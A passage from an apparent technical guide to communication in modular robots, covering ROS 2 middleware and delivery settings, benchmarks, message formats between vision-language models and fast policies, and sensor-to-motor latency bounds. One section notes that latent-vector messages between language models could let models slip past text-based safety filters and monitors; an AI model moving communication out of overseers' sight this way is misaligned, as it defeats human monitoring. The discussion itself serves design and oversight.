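Modules on the same board can bypass the network by using shared-memory transport, in which a publisher writes a message into memory that the subscribers can also read. Zenoh and DDS implementations such as Fast DDS support this. It saves the most copying for images, because the ordinary route copies every frame through the operating system once for each subscriber.

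Sending a message can still take processor time. ROS 2 serialises messages even when both modules are on the same board, and Lee and colleagues note that this prevents ROS 2 programs from using Zenoh's fastest shared-memory path. Research systems such as Agnocast avoid serialisation by letting the subscriber read the publisher's memory directly. In May 2026, ROS 2 gained a way to pass data between modules without copying it in and out of a graphics processor. According to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*, this feature worked only with Fast DDS at launch.

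A microcontroller, such as one that reads fingertip sensors, has too little memory for full ROS 2. Micro-ROS instead runs a small client on the microcontroller, which provides the familiar ROS 2 functions, and an agent on a larger board, which connects the client to the DDS network. The client runs its tasks in a fixed order chosen by the programmer, which makes timing easier to predict. It can also read all its inputs at the start of each cycle, so every task in that cycle works from the same values.

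If the agent crashes, the microcontroller loses contact with the rest of the robot, but its program keeps running. A microcontroller that drives a motor therefore needs its own rule for when to stop it.

### The default in the current ROS 2 release

Lyrical Luth, the current ROS 2 release, came out on 22 May 2026 and is supported until May 2031. Its default middleware is Fast DDS, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Lyrical Luth* page. A reply in the forum thread *Upcomming RMW Feature Freeze* confirmed this to a user who had expected Zenoh. The project's management committee had not considered changing the default for this release but could do so for a later one. Zenoh has had the highest level of support since the 2025 release.

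The default middleware also depends on which packages are installed. According to *About Different Middleware Vendors*, a page in the ROS 2 documentation for the 2025 release, ROS 2 uses Fast DDS if it is installed and otherwise uses the first middleware package in alphabetical order. Two boards with different packages can therefore start with different middleware. If one uses DDS and the other Zenoh, they can't communicate without a bridge program. Naming the middleware explicitly on every board is safer.

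### The delivery settings

The ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings* page defines eight basic delivery settings. The examples in the last column apply them to the cup-fetching robot.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Whether to keep only the latest messages or all of them, within memory limits | Keep the latest | Keep only the latest cup positions |
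| Depth | How many of the latest messages to keep | 10 | 1 for camera images |
| Reliability | Whether to resend lost messages ("reliable") or not ("best effort") | Reliable | Reliable for "put the cup down" |
| Durability | Whether a late subscriber receives stored messages ("transient local") or only new ones ("volatile") | Volatile | Transient local for a map of the kitchen |
| Deadline | The longest expected gap between messages | None | 50 ms for images sent every 33 ms |
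| Lifespan | The age at which a message expires | None | 100 ms for cup positions |
| Liveliness | Whether any message from a module shows that all its publishers are alive, or each must confirm it separately | Set by the middleware | Separate confirmation for cup positions |
| Lease duration | How long a publisher can go without showing that it is alive | None | 200 ms for cup positions |

Some DDS settings guarantee less than their names suggest. Lee and colleagues point out that reliability is the only main setting that enforces a delivery behaviour, while others, such as deadline and transport priority, only signal or hint. If the camera misses a 50-millisecond deadline, ROS 2 can run a function that the developer has written for that event, but without one the arm carries on. In DDS, whether transport priority has any effect depends on the implementation, whereas Zenoh does use priorities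 when it sends data.

The lifespan setting makes ROS 2 silently drop expired messages, rather than only signal a problem. A short lifespan can keep the hand from reaching for the cup's old position. But if the boards' clocks disagree, ROS 2 can also drop fresh messages, and the effect on the arm module would be the same as if the vision module had stopped.

If the durability setting on the arm command topic stores messages for late subscribers, an arm module that restarts after a crash could receive a command from before it. ROS 2 uses volatile durability for services for a similar reason, since a restarted server might otherwise carry out an outdated request.

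DDS also requires the two ends of a topic to have compatible settings. A publisher offers a quality of service, a subscriber requests a minimum, and DDS connects them only if the offer is at least as strict as the request. If an engineer switches the camera topic from reliable to best effort, a vision module that accepts best effort keeps working, but a safety monitor that requests reliable delivery stops receiving images. ROS 2 can report the mismatch as an event, but this helps only if someone has written code to respond to it.

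### How resending delivers old images

The default settings suit commands better than camera images. Suppose the camera board uses the defaults to send 30 frames a second over Wi-Fi, and interference blocks the link for 300 milliseconds. Nine frames build up in the publisher's store, which has room for ten. When the link recovers, the publisher sends them oldest first.

If the link can carry 60 of these frames a second, the first frame to arrive is more than 300 milliseconds old, and the vision board needs another 300 milliseconds to catch up. A cup sliding at 20 centimetres a second has moved 6 centimetres since that first frame, and the fingers have only 2 centimetres to spare. A count of lost messages would not reveal the delay, because none were lost. With best-effort delivery and a depth of one, the robot would miss most of those frames and then see the cup in its current position.

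A slow subscriber can cause the same problem even on a perfect network. If the vision module needs 125 milliseconds per frame and 30 frames arrive each second, its ten-frame queue stays full. Casini and colleagues explain that ROS 2 normally handles queued messages in order of arrival, so the module always works on a frame about 300 milliseconds old. Setting the subscriber's queue depth to one fixes this.

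ROS 2 has a ready-made sensor-data profile with best-effort delivery and a smaller queue. Reliable delivery suits messages that no newer message will replace, such as a spoken request or a new goal for the arm. For the cup's position, a designer can combine reliable delivery with a queue depth of one and a short lifespan, so that the middleware resends only recent positions.

### A benchmark on wired Ethernet

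Klüner and colleagues compared Fast DDS and Zenoh with vSomeIP, an open-source version of a protocol that carmakers use. They connected four small Intel computers, each with a Core i5-7260U processor and 8 GB of memory, through a 1-gigabit Ethernet switch and synchronized their clocks. They ran 142 experiments, calling the middleware directly rather than through ROS 2.

The motion-sensor messages were 1 kilobyte each, at 200 a second, and the camera messages were 4 megabytes each, at 50 a second. The table gives the median time from sending to receiving, in milliseconds. Fast DDS and Zenoh used best-effort delivery. vSomeIP used best effort for the motion sensor and reliable delivery for the camera, because its best-effort mode can't send large messages.

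| Message and route | Fast DDS | Zenoh | vSomeIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor, one board | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Motion sensor, two boards | 0.49 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Camera, one board | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23 |
| Camera, two boards | 35 | 39 | 56 |
| Camera, one sender and three receivers | 103 | 92 | 123 |
| Camera, three senders and one receiver | None arrived | 66 | 74 |

For large images, the speed of the cable affects delay more than the choice between Fast DDS and Zenoh. Four megabytes take 32 milliseconds to cross a 1-gigabit link, so Fast DDS added only about 3 milliseconds. Three receivers need three copies, which take 96 milliseconds to send, close to the measured times. Using a faster cable or putting the vision module on the camera's board would save far more time than changing the middleware.

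The choice of middleware matters more for small, frequent messages. Helix's arm policy, for example, issues targets every 5 milliseconds. Zenoh's 3.2 milliseconds would use up most of that interval, and vSomeIP's 7.8 would exceed it.

Fast DDS lost every image when three computers sent to one. Klüner and colleagues suspected that it had trouble splitting large messages into packets at high data rates, and found that smaller or less frequent messages got through. The 1 Gbit/s link also couldn't carry the full load, since one camera stream at these settings needs 1.6 Gbit/s and three need 4.8 Gbit/s. Zenoh and vSomeIP must therefore have delayed or skipped some images, which the latency figures don't show, but this is still better for a robot than receiving no images.

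Reliable delivery sometimes performed poorly even over a cable. When one motion sensor sent to three receivers through Fast DDS, median latency rose from 1.2 milliseconds with best effort to 178 with reliable delivery. The reliable configuration also kept every message and raised peak memory use by about 1.8 GB. Klüner and colleagues considered their comparison of delivery settings inconclusive because the settings hardly affected other message types. They also measured the time to the first message after start-up, which matters when a board restarts mid-task. Between two boards, the medians were about 12 milliseconds for Zenoh, 52 for Fast DDS and 98 for vSomeIP.

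These numbers are a rough guide to how a ROS 2 robot would perform, because ROS 2 adds its own processing time and runs Zenoh over TCP, while the test used UDP. Zenoh's reliable mode didn't work yet, so the benchmark has no results for it.

### What changes on a wireless link

The ranking can reverse on a wireless link. Klüner and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Zhang and others (2023) in which Cyclone DDS, another DDS implementation, had lower latency than Zenoh on Ethernet, but Zenoh had lower latency and higher throughput over Wi-Fi and 4G.

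Packet loss affects large messages most. Lee and colleagues explain that the network splits an image into fragments of about 1,400 bytes and that the receiver needs all of them. An uncompressed 640 by 480 frame makes 659 fragments. If the link loses one fragment in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that a frame arrives whole is 0.999 to the power of 659, or about 52 percent. After ten-to-one compression, the frame makes 66 fragments and the chance rises to about 94 percent. Real wireless losses tend to come in bursts, so these are rough estimates.

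Resending lost data can waste capacity and cause further losses. If the operating system does the splitting, DDS can't track individual fragments and may request the whole image again because one is missing. Engineers can reduce this waste by limiting DDS packets to a size the network can carry unsplit. Even then, DDS can't distinguish packets lost to brief interference from those lost because the link was full. If the link was full, each resent packet adds to the load and causes further losses. In one experiment that the survey cites, latency and message loss rose sharply as the number of ROS 2 modules on a lossy wireless network grew from two to five.

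Multicast discovery also causes problems. Lee and colleagues report that it was unusable over Wi-Fi in swarms of 20 or more robots. In a forum discussion of the *ROS 2 Alternative middleware report*, a developer from the robotics company PickNik said floods of DDS multicast packets had brought down whole networks in offices and customers' homes. Another participant quoted the report's view that DDS works well on a well-managed network but often needs expert configuration. Using a Zenoh router or a DDS discovery server (a central directory of participants) avoids most of the multicast traffic.

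Robot designers have less evidence about wireless links than they need. Lee and colleagues reviewed 42 studies on the timing overhead of hiding where modules run, and most used wired networks or a single computer. A team with a Wi-Fi robot should therefore run its own timing test in the building where the robot will work, with other devices using the network.

### Message definitions and versions

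Modules can depend on each other in ways that the software diagram doesn't show, such as by sharing a message definition. In ROS 2, a developer writes the definition, such as "object name, x, y, z", and a tool turns it into program code when the modules are built. If someone adds a "confidence" field and rebuilds only the vision board's software, that board and the one receiving its messages no longer agree on the message layout. The boards may fail to connect, or the receiving board may reject or misread the message.

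A change in meaning is harder to catch, as with the degrees and radians in the earlier example. If the vision team starts measuring x, y and z from the robot's chest instead of from the camera, the hand misses the cup.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Coordination with the System-Level Shared State*, call this kind of gradual change "interface drift". They argue that many robots are only partly modular, because the middleware moves messages while their meaning depends on undocumented habits. Their framework, ANCHOR, puts shared information into records with an explicit, agreed format. They tested its latency under load and its recovery after crashes. It is harder to test whether agreed formats also reduce drift over years of development, but a written definition at least gives the vision and arm teams something to check a change against.

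The interface also includes the delivery settings and the middleware version. Switching from reliable to best effort delivery can disconnect a subscriber. In June 2025, an update changed the byte format of some data that Zenoh attaches to ROS 2 messages. According to *Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy*, version 0.2.5 could not communicate with version 0.2.3, and trying to do so would crash the process.

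For a short time before that, a fault in the build system had also given ARM and Intel-type computers different versions. After a routine update, the ARM-based Jetson and the Intel computer in the same robot could have had different versions, even if nobody had changed a module or a message definition. The maintainers said the format change improved performance and communication with microcontrollers, and promised to keep the format compatible from the 2025 release onwards.

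The safest approach is to treat all the boards as one product. The team records the exact version of every package, updates all the boards together and has each board compare versions with the others before the motors start. When a message's format has to change, the team can publish the new format on a new topic and keep the old topic until every module has switched. Treating the boards as one product makes the modules less independent, because the arm team can no longer install an update without checking the vision board.

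### Matching the link and settings to the situation

The choices below are starting points for a ROS 2 robot, and measurements on the real hardware should overrule them.

| Situation | Link | Middleware and settings |
|---|---|---|
| A few motors with modest command rates | CAN | None on the bus; one program connects it to ROS 2 |
| Many joints at 1,000 commands a second | EtherCAT | None on the bus; one program connects it to ROS 2 |
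| Sensors on a microcontroller | Serial cable or Ethernet | Micro-ROS, with its agent on a larger board |
| Camera and vision module on one board | Shared memory | Fast DDS; best effort, depth 1 |
| Uncompressed 640 × 480 video to another board | Gigabit Ethernet | Fast DDS; best effort, depth 1 |
| Uncompressed 1920 × 1080 video to another board | 2.5-gigabit Ethernet or faster | Fast DDS; best effort, depth 1 |
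| Video over Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi, with compression | Zenoh; best effort, depth 1 |
| Cup positions | Ethernet | Fast DDS; reliable, depth 1, short lifespan |
| Spoken requests and new goals | Ethernet or Wi-Fi | Reliable, volatile |
| Map of the kitchen | Ethernet or Wi-Fi | Reliable, transient local, depth 1 |
| Many robots on one Wi-Fi network | Wi-Fi | Zenoh with a router, or DDS with a discovery server |

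## Choosing what the modules tell each other

Even on a fast, reliable link, a message is useful only if it contains what the receiving module needs. When the vision board finds a green cup, it could send the arm board a sentence, a position, a rough movement or a list of numbers from inside a neural network. The choice affects what information the message leaves out, whether an engineer can understand it, and how much retraining a replacement module needs.

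| Content | Example | Size of one message | What it leaves out | Can a person read it? | Can engineers replace one module alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | "The green cup is on the counter, left of the kettle" | About 50 bytes | Exact positions and timing | Yes | Usually, but new wording can change behaviour |
| Structured data | Name, x, y, z, confidence, time | About 30 bytes | Anything without a field | Yes, with the message definition | Yes, if units and meanings stay the same |
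| Coarse movement commands | "Right, slowly, gripper open" for the next ten steps | About 70 bytes | The target and the reason | Partly | Sometimes, with retraining |
| Latent vector | 512 numbers | About 1,000 bytes | Hard to tell | No | Rarely without retraining |

The sizes are rough estimates, but none of these messages would strain a network. Sending the vector eight times a second takes about 66 kbit/s, while one uncompressed 640 by 480 camera stream takes 221 Mbit/s. The messages are also much smaller than the block of intermediate results that slowed down the split version of π0, so a designer can ignore their size and compare them on the other columns.

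### Plain sentences

In *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (2024), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues at OpenMind, a robot software developer, describe a robot dog whose modules exchange English text. A vision-language model describes the most interesting thing in the camera's view, and a speech module transcribes what people say. Once a second, a "data fuser" joins the two texts into one message, putting "You see" before the description and "You heard this" before the transcript. A large language model on a remote server reads the message and outputs short commands such as "forward" or "turn left". Another module turns these into movements of the robot, a Unitree Go2.

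The text bus carried about 40 bits a second, roughly one five-millionth of the data from that single camera stream. The dog still approached people, barked at strangers and asked whether it could sniff things. The messages also made its behaviour easy to follow, because a person could read "You see a person", then "I want to sniff the human", and see how one led to the other. Schoolchildren could work out that changing one word in the dog's instructions would make it act like a cat.

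The team then added distance readings from a laser scanner so that the dog would avoid obstacles. The language model, which had instructions to act as a dog, turned towards obstacles instead. When the team asked why it had not avoided a dangerous object 32 centimetres to its left, it answered that it was trying to smell it. That answer is also generated text, so it may not describe what caused the turn. The team fixed the problem by changing the message to mention a human 32 centimetres to the left who "looks scared of you".

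The original message was accurate and easy to read. It gave the distance but left the response to a model that was playing a dog. A simple program that stops the legs at a set distance wouldn't depend on the wording and could use the scanner's numbers directly.

Zhong and colleagues present all this as "interim observations", without trial counts or success rates. Their account shows that a robot can run on English messages, but not how often the dog did the right thing. They report, also without figures, that it consistently behaved safely under a set of English rules, which the software added to each model's instructions. They acknowledge that such rules influence the output without determining it, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

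Modules that communicate in English sentences are easy to replace, since any model that reads and writes English can take over. But a new vision model might write "a container" where the old one wrote "a cup", and the language model might then respond differently. Communicating in English is also slow. OpenMind's *Architecture* page describes a later design in which a small language model should respond in 300 milliseconds and a larger one in 2 seconds, while a third writes a critique every 30 seconds. In this design, ordinary ROS 2 code and trained policies handle movement.

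A sentence can also be too vague to correct a mistake. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) gives the example of a robot that mistakes a mushroom for a hammer. The slow model may detect the error, but if the policy only follows commands for whole subtasks, the slow model can only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot reaches for the mushroom again. The paper's remedy is a policy that also follows movement commands such as "move up and right" and commands that point to a place in the image.

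### Structured data

A structured message can give a cup's position to the millimetre in 12 bytes, whereas the phrase "left of the kettle" gives only a direction. But a structured message carries only the fields its designers defined. If the cup is full of hot coffee and the message has no field for contents, the arm board will treat the cup as if it were empty.

Structured data is the easiest of the four to check automatically. A few lines of code can reject a cup position that is outside the arm's reach or has jumped a metre since the last image. Checking a sentence for the same errors would take another language model, which could also make errors.

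It also makes replacing a module easiest, as long as each field keeps its meaning, including units, axes and confidence scores. Two vision models can both report a confidence of 0.9 when one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. If the second replaced the first, an arm module that grasps at anything above 0.8 would miss more often, although every message still had the correct format.

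In some navigation systems, one module sends another a point in the camera image. In *ABot-N1* (2026), a slow model sends a fast model written reasoning and a pixel to head for, and the fast model tracks that pixel until the next update. The same pixel shows a different place once the robot has turned, so *ABot-N1* also gives the fast model the image that the pixel refers to.

### Coarse movement commands

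The slow model can also send a rough version of the movement itself. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, use a slow model to choose the general direction and a fast policy to work out the exact movement. They describe each step of a movement as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The slow model predicts only which of ten levels each number falls into:

level = (value + 1) ÷ 2 × 10, rounded down

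A sideways value of 0.37 gives 6.85, which rounds down to level 6, covering values from 0.2 to 0.4. In the simulated tests, the slow model put ten steps at a time into a queue. The fast policy took five of them, combined them with a new camera image and produced the exact movements.

Wei and colleagues call this a "transparent and interpretable communication protocol", in contrast to latent vectors. They don't report any study in which people read the levels, predicted the movement or spotted a mistake. An engineer could decode level 6 as a moderate movement to one side. But the levels don't include the target, so if the slow model picked the blue cup instead of the green one, its commands would look normal.

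Libra-VLA scored 97.2 percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The next best model in the comparison, π0.5, scored 96.9 percent, a difference of about seven successes in 2,000 trials. The effect of splitting is clearer within the study, where an undivided version scored 88.3 percent and dividing it into two modules with the same number of trainable parameters raised the score to 95.1. Giving the fast policy its own vision network raised it to 97.2.

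The amount of detail in the message also mattered. The score fell to 79.0 with two levels instead of ten, and to 93.9 with 100. Wei and colleagues explain that two levels give the fast policy too little guidance, while 100 are too hard for the slow model to predict, so its errors reach the policy.

Because the levels have a fixed meaning, a new slow model could in principle send them to the old policy, but it might make errors that the policy hasn't learned to correct. The team trained the two modules together. The policy received the correct levels early in training and the slow model's own predictions later, which taught it to correct small errors.

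### Two complete policies and a switch

In *Fast and Accurate* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a slow model and a fast policy each output only a stream of complete movement commands and share no internal features. Either can control the arm alone, using the camera images and the instruction. A small third network chooses which one acts next. When control passes from one to the other, the system averages one movement from each to smooth the change.

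Sun and colleagues say engineers can replace either model without retraining the two together. The interface allows this, but performance depends on how well the models match. The team trained the fast policy on successful runs by the slow model, and training it on human demonstrations instead lowered the average success rate by 4.8 percent. They also trained a separate switching network for each set of simulated tasks. An engineer who replaced the slow model would probably have to repeat at least some of this training.

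On LIBERO, the combined system succeeded in 92.4 percent of trials, compared with 94.15 percent for the slow model alone. The gap was wider when a real two-armed robot had to stack two bowls. The slow model succeeded in all ten runs and took 29 seconds on average, while the combined system succeeded in seven and took 23 seconds. The fast policy alone succeeded in six.

A designer should log every switch between models, because people who plot the movement commands also need to know which model was in control. The switching network receives the state of the robot but no images, so it can't detect that someone has moved a bowl. Averaging can also go wrong, because if one model plans to pass a kettle on the left and the other on the right, the average movement leads straight into the kettle.

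If the slow model's board stopped, the fast policy in this design could still finish the task, though at its lower success rate. Sun and colleagues did not test that case. The same failure would leave many other two-speed systems without guidance.

### Latent vectors

With a latent vector, as in Figure's Helix, designers don't have to decide in advance which details matter. Training determines what the vector contains, so it can include things that are hard to put into message fields, such as how a half-hidden cup is tilted, but it can also omit things the designers assumed it would contain.

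In *OPENHELIX*, Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined this using an open system of the same general type as Helix. The system's slow model is LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The team added one trainable marker to the end of each instruction and used the model's output at that marker as the message. A small connecting layer shrinks this output from 4,096 numbers to 512 and passes it to the fast policy, which also receives its own camera images, depth data and arm position.

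All the tests ran in CALVIN, a simulator that gives a robot arm five tasks in a row. The score is the average number of tasks the arm completes before its first failure, so the maximum is 5.

The team first changed how often the slow model updated the vector, from every step of the fast policy to once every 60 steps, or once per task. The scores hardly changed, even when the objects moved during the task. This is surprising if the vector encodes the objects' positions, because a vector from the start of the task would be wrong after they moved.

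To find out what the vector contained, Cui and colleagues looked for the words closest to it while a blue block moved to the left. The closest words reflected the object, the action and the spatial relations in the instruction, along with some noise. These words hardly changed as the block moved, and "right" always scored higher than "left". The slow model was mostly passing on the instruction, and the fast policy was tracking the block with its own cameras. In a separate test, the fast policy alone grasped moving objects in 46 to 84 percent of trials, depending on how they moved.

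The next test seems to point the other way. When the team removed the images from the slow model's input, the average fell from 3.45 completed tasks to 1.77. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the slow model used the images. But the fast policy averaged 3.27 in the full test without any slow model, so missing visual information in the vector can't fully explain the drop to 1.77. The text-only version may also have sent a vector that the policy couldn't use well.

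Finally, the team gave the slow model an extra training task. Small added networks predicted the arm's position, rotation and gripper state from the vector alone, which forced the slow model to put information from the image into the vector. The average rose to 4.01.

The figures of 3.45, 1.77 and 4.01 come from the first 100 test sequences. The gain from the extra task was much smaller on all 1,000:

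| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the slow model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With the slow model and extra training task | 3.45 | 2.26 |

The slow model therefore helped mainly when the wording was unfamiliar. That is a good reason to include one, but it is a much narrower role than guiding the hand. An engineer who saw only the system diagram would probably assume that the vector kept supplying the policy with information about the scene.

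### Replacing a module that uses vectors

The OpenHelix experiments also show how hard it can be to connect two networks that were not built for each other. The team had to train the connecting layer by itself before training the rest of the system. When they skipped this step, the robot completed no tasks, whichever method they used to train the slow model. The step took only 2,000 of the 100,000 training iterations, but the fast policy needed further training afterwards.

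Some designers try to make the modules more independent. LeVERB, a system for humanoids, passes a vector in one direction only, which reportedly lets developers train the slow and fast networks separately (*LeVERB*, 2025). *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) defines an adapter that should let slow models from different families produce the same kind of vector. However, its reported results all use Qwen models, so they don't show whether a model from another family would work.

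Developers can also add tools that make vectors easier to inspect. For example, *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) trains a small language model to turn its vectors into text, and *DIAL* (2026) displays them as colour maps. These tools are extra modules, so an engineer who updates the slow model may have to retrain or recheck them too.

### Passing hidden states between language models

Language models can also exchange vectors instead of text. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. When the model writes a sentence, it keeps one token at each position and discards the other candidates.

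Du and colleagues had one model plan a simulated household task and send its hidden states to a second model, which carried out the task. On tasks similar to those in training, the second model succeeded 70.5 percent of the time with hidden states and 64.3 percent with the same plan as text. On unfamiliar tasks the figures were 65.4 and 62.4 percent.

Much of the 40,000-bit capacity seems to go unused. After training a model to produce shorter messages, the team cut them from roughly 440 hidden states to eight, and the second model still succeeded on 66.4 percent of the familiar tasks. They report that this reduced the time to produce a message from 9.19 seconds to 0.39.

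This is a strong case for efficiency, but it compares long vector messages with short ones. The long ones are slow because the first model generates the whole plan token by token, so sending the plan as text would take about as long. A short text message would also be quicker than a long vector message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of a different type of language model, lists a matched comparison with text as future work. A designer can't yet assume that vectors would be faster than a ten-word sentence.

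The second model also needs an adapter, a small network that converts the incoming states into a form the model can use. Without the adapter, success fell from 70.5 to 4.0 percent. Hidden states from a Qwen model could guide a Llama model, but only after the team trained the Llama model to use them. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* found no detectable benefit from using a channel trained for one kind of task on another, so a new task may also need new training.

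Du and colleagues acknowledge that such messages make debugging and monitoring harder, and that models could use them to get around safety checks designed for text. A filter that searches for dangerous instructions in English could not read these messages. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* points out that unreadable messages do not protect privacy either. A home robot's log could contain private information that its owner cannot find but that someone with the right network could extract.

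### Sending readable and unreadable content together

A designer can use more than one type of message. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, calls readability the decisive advantage of natural language. It reports that the field has converged on using text where people need to oversee the system and vectors for intermediate messages between models.

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, combines several types of message. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned vectors as the main interface between parts of its model, supplemented by structured data on objects and roads. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also includes text. The company uses a vision-language model for unusual situations. Waymo (2026) says such models are too slow for real-time control and that this one only gives the driving system high-level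 "hints".

A readable message doesn't help much if the receiver acts on something else. In *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025), the slow model writes a goal as a pixel position, such as "(234, 447)", and then produces vectors that should represent the same goal, which the fast policy uses. An engineer can check whether the pixel lies on the doorway the robot should go through, but that doesn't prove that the vectors will lead the robot there.

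### Checking that the receiver uses the message

A fast policy can receive a message and still ignore it. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 so that a slow planner sends the fast policy a series of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the number of steps to get there. An engineer could plot the waypoints and reasonably take them as the robot's plan.

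Xie and colleagues then replaced each target with the arm's current position, in effect telling the arm to stay where it is. The arm moved almost exactly as before. Its movements changed only 0.6 percent as much as they did when the random numbers that the policy uses to generate a movement were redrawn. The success rate on a set of long simulated tasks did not fall. The policy also received the planner's internal features for the image and instruction, and could work out the movement from those. The policy did respond to the number of steps.

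To fix this, the team fed the target into every layer of the policy and changed the training to stop the policy from taking shortcuts. Erasing the target then lowered success on the long tasks by 7.4 points, from 96.2 to 88.8 percent, so the policy still completed most of them without a useful target. The average LIBERO score rose from 95.85 to 98.45 percent, higher than Libra-VLA's. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the fix made little difference to the success rate.

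The format of the message also affected planning speed. The original planner generated each waypoint one number at a time, and a plan took 1,094 milliseconds on the real robot. Generating a whole waypoint at once reduced this to 125 milliseconds and increased the share of time the arms were moving from 29 to 66 percent.

Designers can run a similar test on any kind of message by replacing it with one from a different task. When Du and colleagues did this with hidden states, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5 to 61.4 percent, about the same as with no message. This shows that the second model had been using task-specific information in the messages. If a swap like this changes nothing, designers can't use a log of the messages to explain what the robot did, however readable the log is.

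An engineer could test the cup-fetching robot by putting the green and blue cups side by side, asking for the green one, and replacing the green cup's position in the message with the blue cup's. If the hand still goes to the green cup, the arm policy is getting its target from somewhere other than the message. The test is worth repeating whenever someone replaces or retrains either module, because the new version may rely on different inputs.

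## Calculating the delay from sensor to motor

When a motor moves the hand towards a cup, the movement is based on an image the camera took earlier. The data age is the time between the sensor reading and the action that depends on it. If the cup moves during that time, the hand goes to the wrong place even if every message was correct.

### What makes up the data age

| Part | What happens | What makes it longer |
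|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera collects light and reads out the pixels | Dim light, which needs a longer exposure |
| Queueing | The image waits behind older images or for a free processor | A slow subscriber or a busy board |
| Computing | A module turns the image into a position or a movement | A larger model |
| Sending | The result crosses a cable or wireless link | Large messages or interference |
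| Waiting for the next cycle | The result has arrived, but the receiving module hasn't started its next run | A long interval between runs |

A module that combines data from two sensors can add another wait. ROS 2 has filters that hold a camera image until a depth reading with a similar timestamp arrives. Casini and colleagues report that one filter, LatestTime, doesn't wait for matching timestamps but has a design flaw that can delay messages without limit in some situations.

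*Timing Analysis of Asynchronized Distributed Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures of the worst delay along a chain of modules. The maximum reaction time runs from an event, such as someone nudging the cup, until the system has fully processed it, so it includes the wait for the next image. The maximum data age runs from when the camera takes a sample until the last moment a motor still acts on that sample, so it includes the time an old command stays in force. *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two maximums are equal once the system has started up, so a designer needs to calculate only one.

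### Why each boundary adds a wait

*Latency analysis for data chains of real-time periodic tasks* (Kloda, Bertout and Sorel, 2018) distinguishes two ways of starting a module. In a trigger chain, each module starts when the previous one delivers its data. In a data chain, each module starts at its own regular interval and reads the newest value available, even if that value hasn't changed.

A fast policy and a motor loop usually form a data chain, because they have to keep issuing commands between outputs from the slow model. If a new vector arrives just after the policy has read its inputs, it waits almost a full period for the next run, or almost 5 milliseconds if the policy runs 200 times a second. An image that just misses the start of a slow model's run can wait almost 125 milliseconds if the model runs eight times a second.

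Starting the slow model as each image arrives would remove this wait only if the model were idle. A model that takes 110 milliseconds per image is usually busy if the camera delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Kloda and colleagues also point out that trigger chains need extra synchronisation code, which can cause deadlocks and makes safety certification harder.

On separate boards, the wait also changes slowly as the clocks drift. Suppose modules on two boards both run every 100 milliseconds, and one clock gains 20 microseconds a second on the other, a realistic difference for ordinary quartz clocks. The second module might at first start just after the first one's data arrives, with almost no wait. The schedules then take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to drift through every possible alignment. A ten-minute test covers about an eighth of them and may miss the longest wait.

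When two modules share a processor, faster code can lengthen the delay from sensor to motor. Kloda and colleagues describe a case with three programs. Suppose the arm policy is due to start just before the vision module, which has higher priority, but an urgent program is using the processor. If the urgent program takes its full time, both modules are waiting when it ends, so the vision module runs first and the policy then reads a fresh cup position. If the urgent program finishes early, the policy starts before the vision module is due and reads the old position. The new position then has to wait for the policy's next run.

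A timing anomaly occurs when a module finishes sooner but the total delay from sensor to motor gets longer. Unless these anomalies are removed, a designer can't find the longest delay just by making every module run as slowly as possible. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) presents a way to remove them on a single processor core with fixed priorities, with almost no increase in average delay.

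### The upper bound for a chain

The standard upper bound covers all these alignments. It comes from Davare, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Period Optimization for Hard Real-time Distributed Automotive Systems*, who were choosing how often to run tasks and send messages in a car's electronics. Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, write it as a sum over the modules in the chain:

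longest delay ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

T is a module's period, the time between its scheduled starts. R is its worst-case response time, the longest time from when a run is due to when it finishes. R includes any wait for the processor, so it can be much longer than the time spent computing.

Each period in the sum allows for data that arrives just after a run has started. The first module needs this allowance too, because someone may nudge the cup just after the camera has taken an image. *Estimating Latencies of Task Sequences in Multi-Core Automotive ECUs* (2018) explains that an event can happen at any moment, so a safe bound has to include the longest gap between two runs of the first task.

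Günzel, Chen and colleagues treat each link as an extra task with its own period and response time. If a board sends every result immediately, the link adds only its longest sending time to the bound on the total delay. A field bus that sends at fixed intervals also adds one interval. The bound holds even if the boards' clocks are not synchronised.

The values below are illustrative, in milliseconds, with 1 millisecond for each link.

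| Module | Period | Worst response time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera processing | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Slow model | 125 | 110 | 235 |
| Fast policy | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Motor loop | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Through the slow model, information crosses three links:

58 + 235 + 9 + 1.5 + 3 = 306.5 ms

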